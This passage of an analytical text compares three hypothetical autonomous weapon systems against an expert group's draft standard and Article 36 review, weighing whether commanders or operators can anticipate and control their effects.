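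**The expert group's text.** The systems rank differently on this test. A has limits on target type, duration and area, switches itself off, and can't alter its own parameters. The December draft said that "those responsible for their use" must be able to anticipate and control the effects, which would be hard for A's user, but it did not say who had to set the limits. A's supporters could say that the user controls the effects by choosing the launch point, and its critics could answer that this choice is too imprecise for farmland with traffic on it. B's commander sets the limits that the text lists, so B probably passes even without a link, and C passes more easily.

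C's results depend heavily on the generous assumptions about its operator. If jamming cuts the link and the weapon keeps searching, C gets the same results as B. If the operator has only a symbol on a screen and ten seconds to react, C would probably fail Article 36's requirement for accurate information, and its tracking would be little better than B's. C would probably still pass the expert group's test, because its commander would have set the same limits before launch.
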